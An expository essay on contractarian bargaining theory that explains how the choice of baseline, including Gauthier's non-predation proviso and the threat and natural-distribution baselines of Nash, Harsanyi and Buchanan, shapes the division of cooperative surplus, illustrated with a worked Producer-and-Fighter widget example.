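# Non-predation provisos on the initial bargaining position

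## What a bargaining baseline is and how it changes the outcome

A non-predation proviso excludes from the starting point of a bargain anything people gained by making others worse off. Some philosophers and economists treat morality, or a political constitution, as an agreement that self-interested people would make, and work out its content by asking what terms they would accept. Those terms depend on what each person would have if the talks failed, because someone who would do well without a deal can hold out for more. One way to do well without a deal is to take things from the other party, and the proviso prevents people from getting better terms that way. David Gauthier gave the best-known version in *Morals by agreement* (1986). He traced it, through Robert Nozick, to John Locke's condition that people who acquire property leave "enough, and as good" for others.

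### Why anyone would treat morality as a bargain

Contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes, assume that people are mostly self-interested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes them from contractualists, who follow Kant and assume that the parties already want to justify their conduct to one another. Contractarians assume so little goodwill because they want to give even selfish people a reason to accept fair rules, and a proof that fair-minded people would accept those rules doesn't provide one.

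When everyone pursues their own interest, everyone can end up worse off. *Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier, 1979) describes several factories that can release their waste into the air for free. Each factory saves money by doing so, whatever the others do, but it also suffers from the others' smoke, and the total damage may exceed the total savings. No factory gains by cleaning up alone, so they all keep polluting, although some arrangement would make every one of them better off.

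An agreement to stop the smoke would solve the factories' problem, but it raises two difficulties. First, the factories have to choose one agreement from many. Some of them suffer little from the smoke or would have to spend a lot to stop producing it, so they would gain only if they were compensated, and the amount is open to argument. Second, the factories need a reason to keep the agreement, since each would do best if all the others stopped and it carried on. For Gauthier, rules of justice are the terms that rational people would choose in such situations, and being just means keeping to those terms even when one could gain by cheating. The bargain is hypothetical. We test an existing practice by asking whether rational people would have agreed to it.

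### Baselines, predation and threats

A baseline is what the theorist assumes each party will have if they reach no agreement. Game theorists call it the disagreement point, and Gauthier called it the initial bargaining position. The cooperative surplus is what the parties can produce by agreement beyond the sum of their baselines. Each party keeps its baseline, and the parties negotiate only over the surplus.

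Any flaw in the baseline carries over into the outcome of the bargain. In *Right constraints?*, Lehning (1990) compared the baseline to a knapsack that each person brings to the table, with contents nobody has bargained over. He quoted Gauthier's statement that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position".

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950), which founded the modern theory, covers only cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The baseline raises no difficulty in these cases. If two people who meet to swap goods cannot agree, each goes home with what he brought. But most people who might need a morality or a constitution can rob and hurt each other, and the theorist has to decide whether the baseline should reflect that ability.

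They can do so in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Predation means gaining by making another party worse off, for instance by seizing goods or forcing someone to work. A threat is a commitment to harm the other party if there is no agreement, even when doing so also harms the party making the threat.

### Producer and Fighter

An example adapted from one the philosopher Paul Viminitz gave in 2016 shows how much the choice of baseline affects the outcome. Producer and Fighter both make widgets. Working alone, Producer makes 4 and Fighter makes 2. Working together, they make 10. Each wants as many widgets as possible and does not care how many the other gets. Suppose for now that they split any surplus equally.

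One possible baseline, the non-interaction baseline, is what Producer and Fighter could each expect if the other were absent. Producer then starts from 4 widgets and Fighter from 2. Cooperation adds 4 more, which they split equally, so Producer ends with 6 and Fighter with 4.

Now suppose that Fighter is good at raiding. Without an agreement he raids, Producer defends himself as well as he can, and the fighting destroys one widget. Of the 5 that remain, each has 2.5. Cooperation now adds 5 widgets, which they share equally, and they finish with 5 each. (Viminitz's example has no such raid; the case is an addition, to show predation that pays.)

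Fighter may instead threaten to kill Producer unless they reach an agreement. If he carried out the threat, Producer would have 0 widgets and Fighter would have 1. Producer has no comparable threat. Starting from 0 and 1, cooperation adds 9 widgets, which they split equally, so Producer ends with 4.5 and Fighter with 5.5.

| Baseline | Producer and Fighter without agreement | Surplus | Producer and Fighter with agreement |
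|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interaction | 4 and 2 | 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Raiding | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Threat | 0 and 1 | 9 | 4.5 and 5.5 |

In every row, the two of them agree, work together and make 10 widgets, and Fighter never raids or kills anyone. But his share rises from 4 widgets to 5.5 merely because the baseline, what would have happened without an agreement, includes violence.

The size of the surplus also changes from row to row, because the surplus is whatever lies above the baseline, and a more destructive baseline leaves more above it. This is easy to miss in discussions of Gauthier. Hardin, in *Bargaining for Justice*, described the surplus as the benefit of cooperation over what people might have produced by their own efforts without interacting, a definition that takes its baseline from the first row of the table.

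When the parties split the surplus equally, each gets 5 of the 10 widgets, plus half the amount by which his baseline exceeds the other's, or minus half the amount by which it falls short. Fighter therefore gains half a widget for every widget he adds to his own baseline or takes away from Producer's. Raiding raises his baseline by 0.5 and lowers Producer's by 1.5, so he gains 1 widget in the final division. The threat to kill lowers his baseline by 1 but Producer's by 4, so he gains 1.5 widgets. Under this rule, a threat improves a party's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the other party more than the one making it.

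Predation and threats also differ in what Fighter would do if the talks failed. He would raid, because raiding leaves him with 2.5 widgets instead of the 2 he would make alone, and Producer has every reason to expect this. He would have no reason to kill Producer, because that would leave him with 1 widget, less than he could get by raiding or working alone. The threat to kill gets him something only if Producer believes he would carry it out anyway. A theorist could consistently accept the raiding baseline as a realistic forecast of life without agreement and dismiss the threat baseline as a bluff.

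Gauthier's proviso, which forbids bettering one's own situation through interaction that worsens another's, excludes both and leads to the division of 6 and 4. This is less equal than the division that starts from raiding, but the proviso is not meant to produce equality. It removes the advantage one person gets by harming another but, as Lehning pointed out, lets people bring their unequal talents to the bargain and allows the inequality that results. Starting from raiding gives an even split only because of the numbers chosen here. If the raid had left Fighter with 3 widgets and Producer with 2, Fighter would have come out of the bargain ahead, by 5.5 to 4.5.

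Some philosophers would not set a baseline at all. According to Lehning, John Rawls saw no sense in working out what people would have produced outside society and adjusting their shares to match, since their talents are effective only in cooperation with others. On this view, the 4 widgets that Producer makes alone give him no special claim on the 10. The dispute over the proviso is mostly among people who think a baseline matters but disagree about which one to use.

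### Two rules for dividing the surplus

The equal split has so far been an assumption, but the two most important bargaining rules in this literature give the same answers, at least for Producer and Fighter.

Under Nash's rule, the parties choose the outcome at which the product of their gains over the baseline is largest. Nash laid down conditions that he thought any agreement between equally skilled and fully informed bargainers would meet. They will not settle for an outcome if another would be better for both. If their situations are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally. And if some of the options they passed over had never been available, they would still have made the same choice. He then proved that only the product rule meets these conditions if the choice also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's satisfaction. From the non-interaction baseline, a division of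 6 and 4 gives each party a gain of 2, for a product of 4, while a division of 7 and 3 gives gains of 3 and 1, for a product of 3.

Under Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, the parties should choose the agreement in which the largest concession anyone has to make is as small as possible. Each party begins by claiming the most he could get while leaving the other no worse off than the baseline. His concession is how far he comes down from that claim, as a fraction of the distance between the claim and his baseline. It ranges from zero, if he gets the entire surplus, to one, if he gets none of it. Gauthier argued that rational people would follow this rule, because any agreement requires somebody to concede at least that much, and nobody has a reason to concede more than agreement requires. He also thought the rule fair, because it prevents one party from profiting by pushing another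 into a larger concession than anyone needs to make.

From the non-interaction baseline, Producer can claim at most 8 widgets, leaving Fighter his 2, and Fighter can claim at most 6, leaving Producer his 4. If Producer gets 6 and Fighter gets 4, each gives up 2 of the 4 widgets he could have gained, a concession of one half. At 7 and 3 Fighter would concede three quarters, and at 5 and 5 Producer would concede three quarters. One half is therefore the smallest possible value for the larger of the two concessions. It is also one half from the other two baselines, because each party's best and worst outcomes always differ by the whole surplus.

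The rules agree in this example because the parties can divide the widgets as finely as they like and each values an extra widget the same however many he already has. Widgets then work like money, and Nash showed that bargainers who can pay each other in money, and who value it in this way, end up with the same money profit. In his barter example, which has no such medium, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of satisfaction and Jack gains 5, but we cannot compare Bill's units with Jack's.

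The two rules can also give different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* works through a problem posed by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite in 1955, in which Luke and Matthew compete for a limited resource and failing to agree is worse for Luke. Nash's rule gives Luke a fourteenth of the resource, and Gauthier's gives him at least four times as much. Matthew gets more than Luke under both rules because failing to agree would hurt him less. Theorists have argued at length over which rule is better, but both give the equal split for Producer and Fighter, so the outcome there depends on the choice of baseline rather than the choice between these rules.

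### Whether justice has anything to say about the baseline

In 1979 Gauthier was inclined to think that justice concerns the division of gains from cooperation, and that the baseline from which those gains are measured is neither just nor unjust. He took each person's no-agreement payoff to be the best that person could do given how the others would act without an agreement. For Producer and Fighter, this is the raiding baseline.

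In the same paper, Gauthier described a case that troubled him. Two peoples live on islands far apart. The Purple People have a prosperous, well-run society, while the Green People have squandered their resources and are close to collapse. Only the Purples can cross the sea, and they could wipe out the Greens without fear of retaliation. One party among the Purples proposes to take both peoples' present circumstances as the baseline and look for exchanges that would benefit both. Another party, whom Gauthier called Hobbists, replies that the baseline should be what would happen without an agreement, and that the Purples' best course would then be to kill the Greens and take what they have. From that baseline the Greens have nothing to offer, so there is no surplus to divide and no question of justice.

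The killing would benefit the Hobbists, so they are not making a threat. It would be predation on the largest scale, yet a theory that accepts any existing baseline provides no grounds for objecting to it. Gauthier thought that annihilating the Greens would plainly be wrong, even if the Purples felt nothing for them. He said that to defend this judgement he needed to constrain the baseline with something like Nozick's Lockean proviso, and he admitted that without one he had no answer to the Hobbist. But he had also promised to derive justice from rational self-interest without prior moral assumptions, and a ban on predation looks very much like one.

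By the time Gauthier wrote his book, each of the other two baselines had a prominent advocate, and he rejected both. The economist James Buchanan started from what he called the natural distribution, which is what people end up with when everyone produces, preys on others and defends as suits them best. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had extended his theory to cases in which the parties can make threats, and the economist John Harsanyi placed the baseline at the threat point, where each party carries out its most effective threat. Much later, Viminitz defended the threat baseline for morality itself.

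Producer can complain that any baseline below 4 leaves him worse off because Fighter is willing to hurt him. Fighter can reply that he never agreed to leave Producer alone, and that he has no reason to sign a bargain that ignores what he can do. Which of the three baselines is fair, and which would they accept, given that neither cares about fairness?

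## Baselines that count threats and conquest, from Nash (1953) to Buchanan (1975)

Fighter's threat to kill Producer looks like a bluff. Nash's 1953 theory avoids this problem by making threats binding. Each party first chooses what he will do if the talks fail, and the rules force him to do it. The parties tell each other their threats, and then each demands a share. Each gets what he asked for if there is enough to meet both demands; otherwise, both threats take effect.

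Producer and Fighter could settle on many different pairs of demands. Producer does best to demand 3 of the 10 widgets if he expects Fighter to demand 7, and 6 if he expects Fighter to demand 4. Nash argued that rational players would apply his product rule, measuring their gains from the threat point. In a 1950 paper for the RAND Corporation, he had outlined two ways to derive a solution, one from general conditions, as in his theory of bargains without threats, and the other from a model of the negotiation itself.

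### Choosing a threat

Both parties can predict the bargain that any pair of threats would produce, so each chooses his threat for its effect on that bargain. Producer ends up with 5 widgets plus half the gap between his baseline and Fighter's, so he wants to widen that gap as much as possible, while Fighter wants to narrow or reverse it. When they choose threats, one party's gain is exactly the other's loss, although both will gain from the agreement that follows. The mathematician John von Neumann had already proved that contests of this kind have a solution, provided the players can choose at random among their options.

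In the original example, Producer had no threat to make. Suppose now that he could wreck Fighter's workshop. Doing so would take one widget's worth of effort, and Fighter would lose everything he makes there, which is 2 widgets normally and 1 if he has killed Producer. For each pair of threats, the table shows the shares Producer and Fighter get after they agree.

| | Fighter would work alone | Fighter would raid | Fighter would kill |
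|---|---|---|---|
| Producer would spare the workshop | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 |
| Producer would wreck the workshop | 6.5 and 3.5 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 5 and 5 |

Whatever the other threatens, Producer gets half a widget more by threatening the workshop, and Fighter does best by threatening to kill. If they carried out these threats, they would both have nothing, so all 10 widgets count as surplus and they take 5 each. Producer's new threat has raised his share from 4.5 to 5, although he would never want to carry it out.

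Harsanyi explained why Producer should give ground to a threat that would hurt both of them. He used an idea from the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen, that the party who can tolerate less risk of a breakdown makes the next concession. In the earlier case where only Fighter has a threat, a breakdown leaves Producer with 0 widgets and Fighter with 1. Suppose that each demands 6 widgets and offers the other 4. Producer can have 4 for certain by giving in, so holding out for 6 makes sense only if the chance of a breakdown is below one third. Fighter would still have a widget after a breakdown, so he can hold out at any chance below two fifths. Producer therefore concedes first, and the concessions continue until Producer gets 4.5 widgets and Fighter gets 5.5.

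Harsanyi also extended the threat baseline from two parties to any number, with coalitions threatening one another. He meant the extension as an account of how rational people bargain. In ethics he was a utilitarian, and he did not think people were morally entitled to whatever their threats could get them.

### Braithwaite's musicians and Rawls's complaint

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Richard Braithwaite the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to a moral problem. He did so in a Cambridge lecture in December 1954, where he suggested that game theory might change moral philosophy as much as statistics had changed the social sciences.

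In his example, Luke and Matthew are bachelors in adjoining flats. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, they can hear each other, and they have to divide the evenings between them. On any evening both can play, neither can play, or one can play alone. Each would like to play alone. If he can't, Matthew would rather they both played than neither did, while Luke would rather have silence than both of them playing.

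The philosopher Patrick Suppes explained Braithwaite's method in a review, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (Suppes 1958). Braithwaite built on Nash and even more on the mathematician Howard Raiffa. The method measures one musician's lead over the other for every combination of strategies. The musicians first play a purely competitive game over this lead, and its solution fixes how far ahead Matthew will be. They then cooperate to make themselves as well off as they can without changing that lead. As in Nash's theory, the harm they could do each other determines how they share the gains from cooperation.

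To say that Matthew is ahead, Braithwaite needed to compare Matthew's satisfaction with Luke's. He defined a common unit by assuming that two changes of strategy would benefit the two men equally. In each change, one musician switches from his most cautious strategy to what Braithwaite called the counter-prudential one, while the other stays cautious. Suppes admired the attempt but noted that the defence of this assumption rested almost entirely on the geometry of a parabola, and he doubted that it would persuade two musicians in a quarrel.

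On Braithwaite's analysis, Matthew gets 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected that "to each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness". He argued that Matthew gets the extra evenings only because he minds the noise less than the silence, and that Luke would have the advantage if their tastes were reversed. Rawls then supposed that Matthew is a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays, and that Luke is a violinist who plays sonatas. Luke now has no way to make Matthew's evenings worse, so Braithwaite's analysis implies that it is fair for Matthew to drum whenever he likes.

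Rawls did not think the mathematics was wrong, and he allowed that game theory might describe how rational, amoral egoists would behave and how people sometimes do behave. But he argued that a theory of fairness can't start from the parties' actual preferences and positions. The parties have to commit to principles before they know which disputes will come up, and the restrictions they accept should be the ones a person would want if his enemy were going to assign him his place.

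The complaint became well known through *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, where Rawls held that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. By then he had a more thorough remedy, in which the parties choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their talents or their place in society (Rawls 1999, revised edition). A party might threaten to hold out for better terms, but he wouldn't know which terms were better for him. Rawls concluded that the parties have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense.

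Rawls's complaint counts against the threat baseline as an account of fairness, and the drummer example makes that hard to deny. The complaint is less helpful for finding a different baseline. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a passage from a later book in which Rawls rejected distribution by political power, wealth or native endowment along with distribution by threat advantage. This also excludes the non-interaction baseline.

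Some accepted practices also divide gains by threat advantage. When a union threatens to strike, its members would give up wages to reduce their employer's output, and the settlement depends on how much each side stands to lose. *Negotiation with Threat Strategies* (Blaquiere 1992) uses collective bargaining to illustrate its own version of Nash's theory. Many people think a strike settlement can be fair, perhaps because the law limits what each side can threaten. In that case, the law supplies a moral standard that the threat baseline lacks.

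### Buchanan's natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) worked out what people would do to one another without law, and then what contract they would sign to stop it. He did not rely on binding threats.

Buchanan began with two people, A and B, who have as much as they want of everything except one good. Nobody has to produce this good. At the start of each period, some of it falls on A and some on B, in fixed proportions. There are no property rights, so A keeps his share only if he can stop B from taking it. They can't solve the problem by ordinary trade, because neither has anything else scarce to offer.

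In Buchanan's model, two people can spend effort on taking a good from each other and on guarding what they have, by strength, persuasion or stealth. Each does more of this until the benefit of a little more would only just make up for the added effort. Once both reach that point, neither has reason to change what he is doing, and the resulting holdings are the natural distribution. Buchanan's colleague Winston Bush had worked out the formal properties of this distribution.

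In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, Buchanan argued that people can start to negotiate only when each knows roughly what he will have if they don't. He thought that a world without law would settle into a natural distribution predictable enough for this, and that "chaos" was the wrong word for it. The shares may be very unequal, and nobody has a right to his share, because nobody has agreed to anything.

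A and B both waste effort on attack and defence, so both would gain from a disarmament contract in which each cuts back in return for the other doing the same. In one of Buchanan's examples, A has 10 units in the natural distribution and B has 2, after allowing for the effort of fighting. Once they disarm, A has 15 and B has 7. Each gains 5 units, so A keeps his lead of 8. Buchanan did not propose a rule for dividing the gains. He thought the division would depend on bargaining skill and other factors.

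Each would do better still if he went on raiding while the other disarmed. In a second example, A gets 19 and B gets 7 if both keep the contract, and they get 9 and 2 if neither does. If only A cheats, he gets 22, and if only B cheats, he gets 11. When there are only two people, each knows that cheating would bring back the fighting. In a large group, one person's cheating has almost no effect on how the others behave, so the parties also need to agree on a state that will enforce the contract.

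The natural distribution continues to matter under the law. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter of the book, Buchanan supposed that A and B have lived for some time with 15 and 7 units, and that A comes to believe that their strengths have changed. A thinks they would now have 6 each if the law collapsed. He may then offer to move to 13 and 9, giving up 2 units to make the rest more secure. He would still have a lead of 4 units, whereas an equal division of the gains from 6 and 6 would leave them with 11 each.

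Buchanan used this to explain why some heirs to large fortunes support redistribution. They may talk about justice, but they also hold property they could not defend in a real struggle, and they may be better off surrendering part of it. People whose wealth lies in their own strength or intelligence would be less exposed. So a baseline that counts predation doesn't always favour the rich.

### Why producers have no special claim

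A model in which people fight over goods that simply appear leaves out production. When Buchanan added it, he found no reason for the parties to start from a rule that each keeps what he makes. If both would be better off under that rule than in the natural distribution, they might well choose it, because it is simple and everyone can see what it requires. But a successful predator may be worse off under the rule, in which case he will refuse it.

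Producer and Fighter are in this position if they cannot work together and can only agree to stop fighting. Fighter has 2.5 widgets when he raids and would have 2 if he lived on his own work, so Producer has to give him more than half a widget to get his agreement. Producer has 2.5 widgets under raiding and makes 4 in peace, so he gains from any deal in which he gives up less than 1.5. On Buchanan's account, Producer secures his right to the widgets he keeps by giving some to Fighter, who had been stealing from him.

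The same reasoning applies to conquest. If A is much stronger than B, A may be able to eliminate B, and the natural distribution is then whatever A has once B is gone. Gauthier's Hobbists reached this conclusion about the Green People. But A may do better by letting B live and work, then seizing nearly everything he produces. If they negotiate from there, Buchanan expected something like a slave contract, in which B agrees to produce for A and A lets him keep a little more than bare subsistence. Both gain because A puts less effort into seizing goods and B into resisting. Buchanan admitted that this was a somewhat tortuous way to interpret slavery, but he wanted a theory that would apply however unequal people were.

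Buchanan could have avoided the result by ruling out coerced starting points or by assuming that people begin as equals. He refused to assume equality because a theory that depended on it would fail if people turned out to be unequal. He thought he could give freedom a stronger foundation by showing that even unequal and self-interested people would establish legal rights.

He also thought there was no source for a prior moral standard. He wrote in the preface that rules for living together "are not going to be handed down from on high". In the final chapter, *Beyond Pragmatism*, he placed ultimate value on the process of reaching agreement and counted whatever emerges from it as good. He suspected that anyone who described the good society in detail was willing to impose it on people who had not agreed. A ban on counting the gains of predation would be an imposed standard of this kind, since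 the predators have not agreed to it.

Buchanan left open whether people have some inner reluctance to steal. If they do, the natural distribution will reflect it, and if the reluctance is strong enough, everyone will keep what they produce. But he would not put it into the model just because it would be good for people to have.

This position has more moral content than it appears to, and Buchanan did not claim to have escaped every normative influence. Treating agreement as the test of what is good is itself a moral view, and the slave contract is a hard case for it. In a 1998 foreword to the book, Hartmut Kliemt wrote that Buchanan's deepest ethical concern was respect for individual autonomy. It is hard to see how a contract respects B's autonomy if he signs it because A will otherwise take everything he makes.

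### The case for a realistic baseline

The strongest argument for counting predation in the baseline is that it would really happen. People decide whether to sign an agreement by comparing it with what they would have without it. Suppose raiding would leave Fighter with 4.5 widgets, while an agreement bargained from the non-interaction baseline would give him 4. He will reject that agreement, even if he is told that he shouldn't raid. A contractarian who wants to give selfish people a reason to accept the rules has to offer Fighter at least 4.5.

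With the original numbers the argument proves less, because Fighter would still do better taking 4 than going back to raiding. He can ask for 5, but Producer can ask for 6, and knowing that Fighter would raid without a deal doesn't settle who will give way. The outcome without a deal sets the least that each party will accept. Showing that they must also measure their gains from that point takes a further argument, which Nash's and Harsanyi's theories of bargaining were meant to supply.

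Nash's baseline is less realistic than Buchanan's because its threat point depends on binding threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave Nash's solution a firmer basis by formalising a suggestion that he made but did not pursue. They also applied similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other indefinitely and can make contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem for them than in Nash's one-off game. This makes the threat baseline more plausible for neighbours or trading partners than for strangers who meet once.

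Buchanan's baseline has a different weakness, which is that nobody can observe what people would have without law once they have lived under it for a long time. When A offers to move from 15 and 7 to 13 and 9, he is guessing how a fight that has not taken place would turn out. Buchanan noted that a concertmaster's skill might be worth nothing without law. To know her baseline, a violinist would have to estimate how well she could steal food and defend it, and her neighbours might reach a very different estimate.

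Even where everyone agrees about the natural distribution, the weaker party may wonder why he should keep making concessions for peace once the other has disarmed. *Liberties, Not Rights* (Torek 1994) summarises Gauthier's argument that the weaker party would have no good reason to, since resuming the fight would benefit nobody.

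## Gauthier's proviso of 1986: what it forbids and what it allows

To answer the Hobbists, Gauthier (1986) held in chapter VII of *Morals by Agreement* that the baseline must exclude whatever people get by taking advantage of others, which he defined as bettering oneself by worsening their situation. He adapted this condition from a rule about property that Nozick had found in Locke.

### From acquiring land to all conduct

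Locke believed that the earth belonged to everyone in common, so he had to explain how one person could acquire part of it without wronging the rest. He argued that people own their labour and acquire whatever they mix it with, provided they don't waste it and they leave "enough, and as good" for others. DesRoches (2019) quotes Locke's comparison of land to water. Someone who drinks deeply from a river does his neighbour no harm, because the neighbour still has a whole river.

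Good land is usually scarcer than river water, and when land runs short, every field one person encloses leaves less for the next. Torek notes Gauthier's remark that Locke's condition, taken seriously, would stop anyone from acquiring scarce goods.

Nozick avoided this result in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by keeping what he took to be the purpose of the condition and dropping its wording. *Providing for Rights* (Hubin and Lambeth 1988) explains that he thought Locke wanted to prevent one person's acquisitions from leaving others worse off. Under Nozick's rule, someone who takes an unowned thing gains no permanent right to it if people who can no longer use it end up worse off as a result. A latecomer who finds no free land may have no complaint under this rule. Nozick argued that private property makes a society more productive, and the latecomer may gain more from that than he loses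 by having no land to claim.

Nozick's proviso covers only the acquisition of property, and he had separate rules for other conduct, including a ban on aggression. Gauthier wanted one rule for everything that people do to each other before they reach an agreement. A bargainer can improve his baseline by enslaving his neighbours as well as by fencing off their pasture, so a rule about land alone would still allow a lot of predation. Gauthier also hoped to use the proviso to derive rights that earlier writers had assumed, including people's ownership of their bodies. Hubin and Lambeth point out that Locke had defended that right only with a theological argument.

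Once the rule covers all conduct, a flat ban on worsening anyone's situation becomes too strict. Torek, for another purpose, describes people trapped with a limited supply of air. Every breath one of them takes shortens the time left to the others, so a flat ban would require each of them to stop breathing.

Gauthier therefore added an exception to his proviso, which forbids people to worsen the situation of others "except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own position". According to Torek, a person who can avoid a loss only by imposing one on somebody else must make the imposed loss as small as he can. But Gauthier did not require the two losses to be in proportion, so Hubin and Lambeth objected that a person could do great harm to others to avoid slight harm to himself.

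Lehning quotes Gauthier's description of the resulting constraint as the weakest that makes interaction mutually advantageous, so far as that is possible, and the strongest that still leaves people free to advance their own interests.

### How to measure worsening and bettering

We need a baseline to judge whether one person has worsened another's situation, and Gauthier chose the other party's absence. An act by A worsens B's situation if B would have been better off with A absent. A betters his own situation through interaction with B if he prefers what he gets to what he would have had with B absent. The absent person differs between the two tests because, as Hubin and Lambeth observe, it would make no sense to ask how well A would have done in his own absence.

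Fighter's raid meets both conditions because it leaves Producer with 2.5 widgets instead of 4, and Fighter with 2.5 instead of 2. The proviso therefore rules out the raiding baseline.

"Better" and "worse" refer to each person's own preferences, measured by expected utility. We compare Producer's situation with what Producer would have had, and Fighter's with what Fighter would have had, so we don't need to know whether Fighter's gain is larger than Producer's loss. Gauthier therefore doesn't need a common unit of utility, which Braithwaite had to invent before he could say that Matthew was ahead of Luke.

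Torek takes "absence" to mean being away or unavailable for interaction, so it need not mean death. Hubin and Lambeth complain that Gauthier left the length of the absence unclear, and what the proviso forbids can depend on whether we imagine someone gone for an afternoon or never born.

Gauthier also gave a shorter version of the proviso, which most later writers use. It forbids "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". The two versions differ over pointless harm, although Gauthier presented the shorter one as a more convenient way to put the same thing. If A breaks B's windows and gets nothing out of it, the longer version forbids this because A had no need to do it, but the shorter version allows it because A is no better off. Torek follows the shorter version and accepts that the proviso therefore does not forbid harming people as such.

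The gap is narrower than it looks, because Gauthier applied the rule to people who are indifferent to each other's welfare. Such people would not break windows for no gain, but they might still make threats that they would gain nothing by carrying out. If Fighter killed Producer, he would have 1 widget instead of the 2 he could make in Producer's absence, so he would not better his situation. The shorter version, applied to the killing alone, therefore does not forbid it.

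The longer version does rule it out, since Fighter has no loss to avoid. Gauthier's summary of the chapter, reproduced in the blog post *24. Morals by Agreement*, also rules it out. He wrote in the summary that nobody should be worse off in the initial bargaining position than she would be with no interaction. Producer has 0 widgets at the threat point and would have 4 with no interaction, so the threat point cannot serve as the baseline.

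### Applying the test

The shorter version and the exception together give a procedure with three questions.

1. Is the other person worse off than he would be if the agent were absent? If not, the proviso allows the act.
2. Is the agent better off, through dealing with this person, than he would be if the person were absent? If not, the proviso again allows the act.
3. Would every alternative have left the agent worse off than he would be in the other person's absence? If so, he may go ahead, but he must choose the option that costs the other person least. If not, the proviso forbids the act.

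The table applies the first two questions to five acts. Each number represents how well one person does by his own standards. The numbers are invented, except those for the raid.

| Act | The other person, compared with the agent's absence | The agent, compared with the other's absence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter raids Producer | 2.5 instead of 4 | 2.5 instead of 2 | Forbidden |
| Walking past a drowning stranger | 0 instead of 0 | 10 instead of 10 | Allowed |
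| Pushing a stranger into the water and taking his bag | 0 instead of 10 | 12 instead of 10 | Forbidden |
| Dumping waste upstream of another fisherman | 6 instead of 10 | 10 instead of 10 | Allowed |
| Seizing a farmer's harvest | 2 instead of 10 | 13 instead of 5 | Forbidden |

Gauthier distinguished worsening someone's situation from failing to better it, using what would have happened in the other person's absence as the baseline. If a stranger is already drowning, a passer-by who doesn't throw him a rope has not worsened his situation, however easy the rescue, because the stranger would have drowned anyway. Pushing a stranger off a jetty does worsen his situation, because he would have stayed safe and dry if the other person had been absent.

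The thief's gain also matters. He profits from the stranger's presence, because the bag would not have been on the jetty without its owner. If he had pushed the stranger into the water only to take his place on the jetty, he would pass the second question, because he could have had that place with the stranger absent.

The proviso allows the polluter's conduct for a similar reason. Gauthier imagined people who fish along a river, one of whom dumps his waste into the water and kills many of the fish downstream. He would do the same if nobody lived below him, so he gains nothing from the downstream fisherman's presence and isn't taking advantage of it. Hubin and Lambeth remark that this verdict might shock Locke. It also departs from Nozick, who, according to Torek, required polluters to compensate the people they harm, whether or not the polluters benefit from those people's presence.

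A raider who seizes a farmer's harvest is better off because of the farmer's work, since without it there would be no grain. The farmer is worse off than he would be in the raider's absence, because he meant to eat the grain. Torek notes that a violation of the proviso requires both facts. If the crop had grown wild, or if the farmer had intended to let it rot, taking it would not violate the proviso.

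The farmer may have harmed a neighbour by planting the field, since she might have planted it herself if he had not got there first. Gauthier answered that the farmer's gain doesn't come from the neighbour, because he would have grown the same crop if she had never existed. Her loss is incidental to his benefit, so the proviso allows him to go on farming.

This case also shows that the proviso does not guarantee everyone what they would have in the absence of others. If two families need the same fertile valley, each would do better without the other, but they cannot both have the whole valley. The proviso uses the absence of others as a baseline for judging what people do, and it cannot remove the losses that come from living alongside other people.

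The five cases in the table show little about the third question, because the agents who failed the first two could have left the other person alone. To see what the exception does, suppose that circumstances force Fighter to choose among three courses. In the first, he ends up with 3 widgets and Producer loses 2. In the second, he ends up with 2 widgets, as many as he would have in Producer's absence, and Producer loses 1. In the third, he ends up with 1 widget and Producer loses nothing. Fighter doesn't have to accept the loss in the third course. But he isn't allowed to take the 3 widgets, because he can avoid a loss by settling for 2. If the second course were not available, he would be allowed to take the 3 widgets even though Producer would lose 2.

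### Rights over one's own powers

Gauthier next used the test to derive rights, as Hubin and Lambeth explain. Without markets or cooperation, people may do anything that the proviso doesn't forbid. A person is therefore at liberty to use a thing whenever his use of it passes the test. He has an exclusive right to use it when his own use passes and anyone else's would fail.

People first acquire exclusive rights in this way to their own bodies and abilities. A person alone in the world could use her own strength and intelligence but nobody else's. The proviso allows her to go on using her own powers after other people arrive, because she does not better her situation through interaction with them or worsen theirs simply by doing so. It forbids any of them to put her to work for his own purposes, because he would gain something he could not have had in her absence and she would lose the use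 of those powers.

She would be worse off if she had to stop using her own powers, whereas he would only fail to become better off if he had to leave her powers alone. The distinction between making someone worse off and failing to make them better off, which excused the passer-by at the water's edge, is therefore also an argument against forced labour.

The argument depends on the factual assumption that one person cannot use another's powers without interfering with the other's own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth later challenged this assumption with cases of use without interference. Where the assumption holds, the proviso rules out Buchanan's slave contract. A's seizures improve his situation by worsening B's, so they cannot be part of the baseline, and without them B would have no reason to accept the contract.

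The right to one's powers protects unequal powers. Gauthier illustrated this with sixteen Robinson Crusoes, each alone on an island. They differ in strength, intelligence and energy, and some islands have better supplies than others. Gauthier held that if each Crusoe provides for himself with what his island offers, no outcome can be unjustified. A strong Crusoe who sends nothing to a weak one does not worsen the weak one's situation. Forcing the strong Crusoe to send food would make the weak one better off through interaction that left the strong one worse off.

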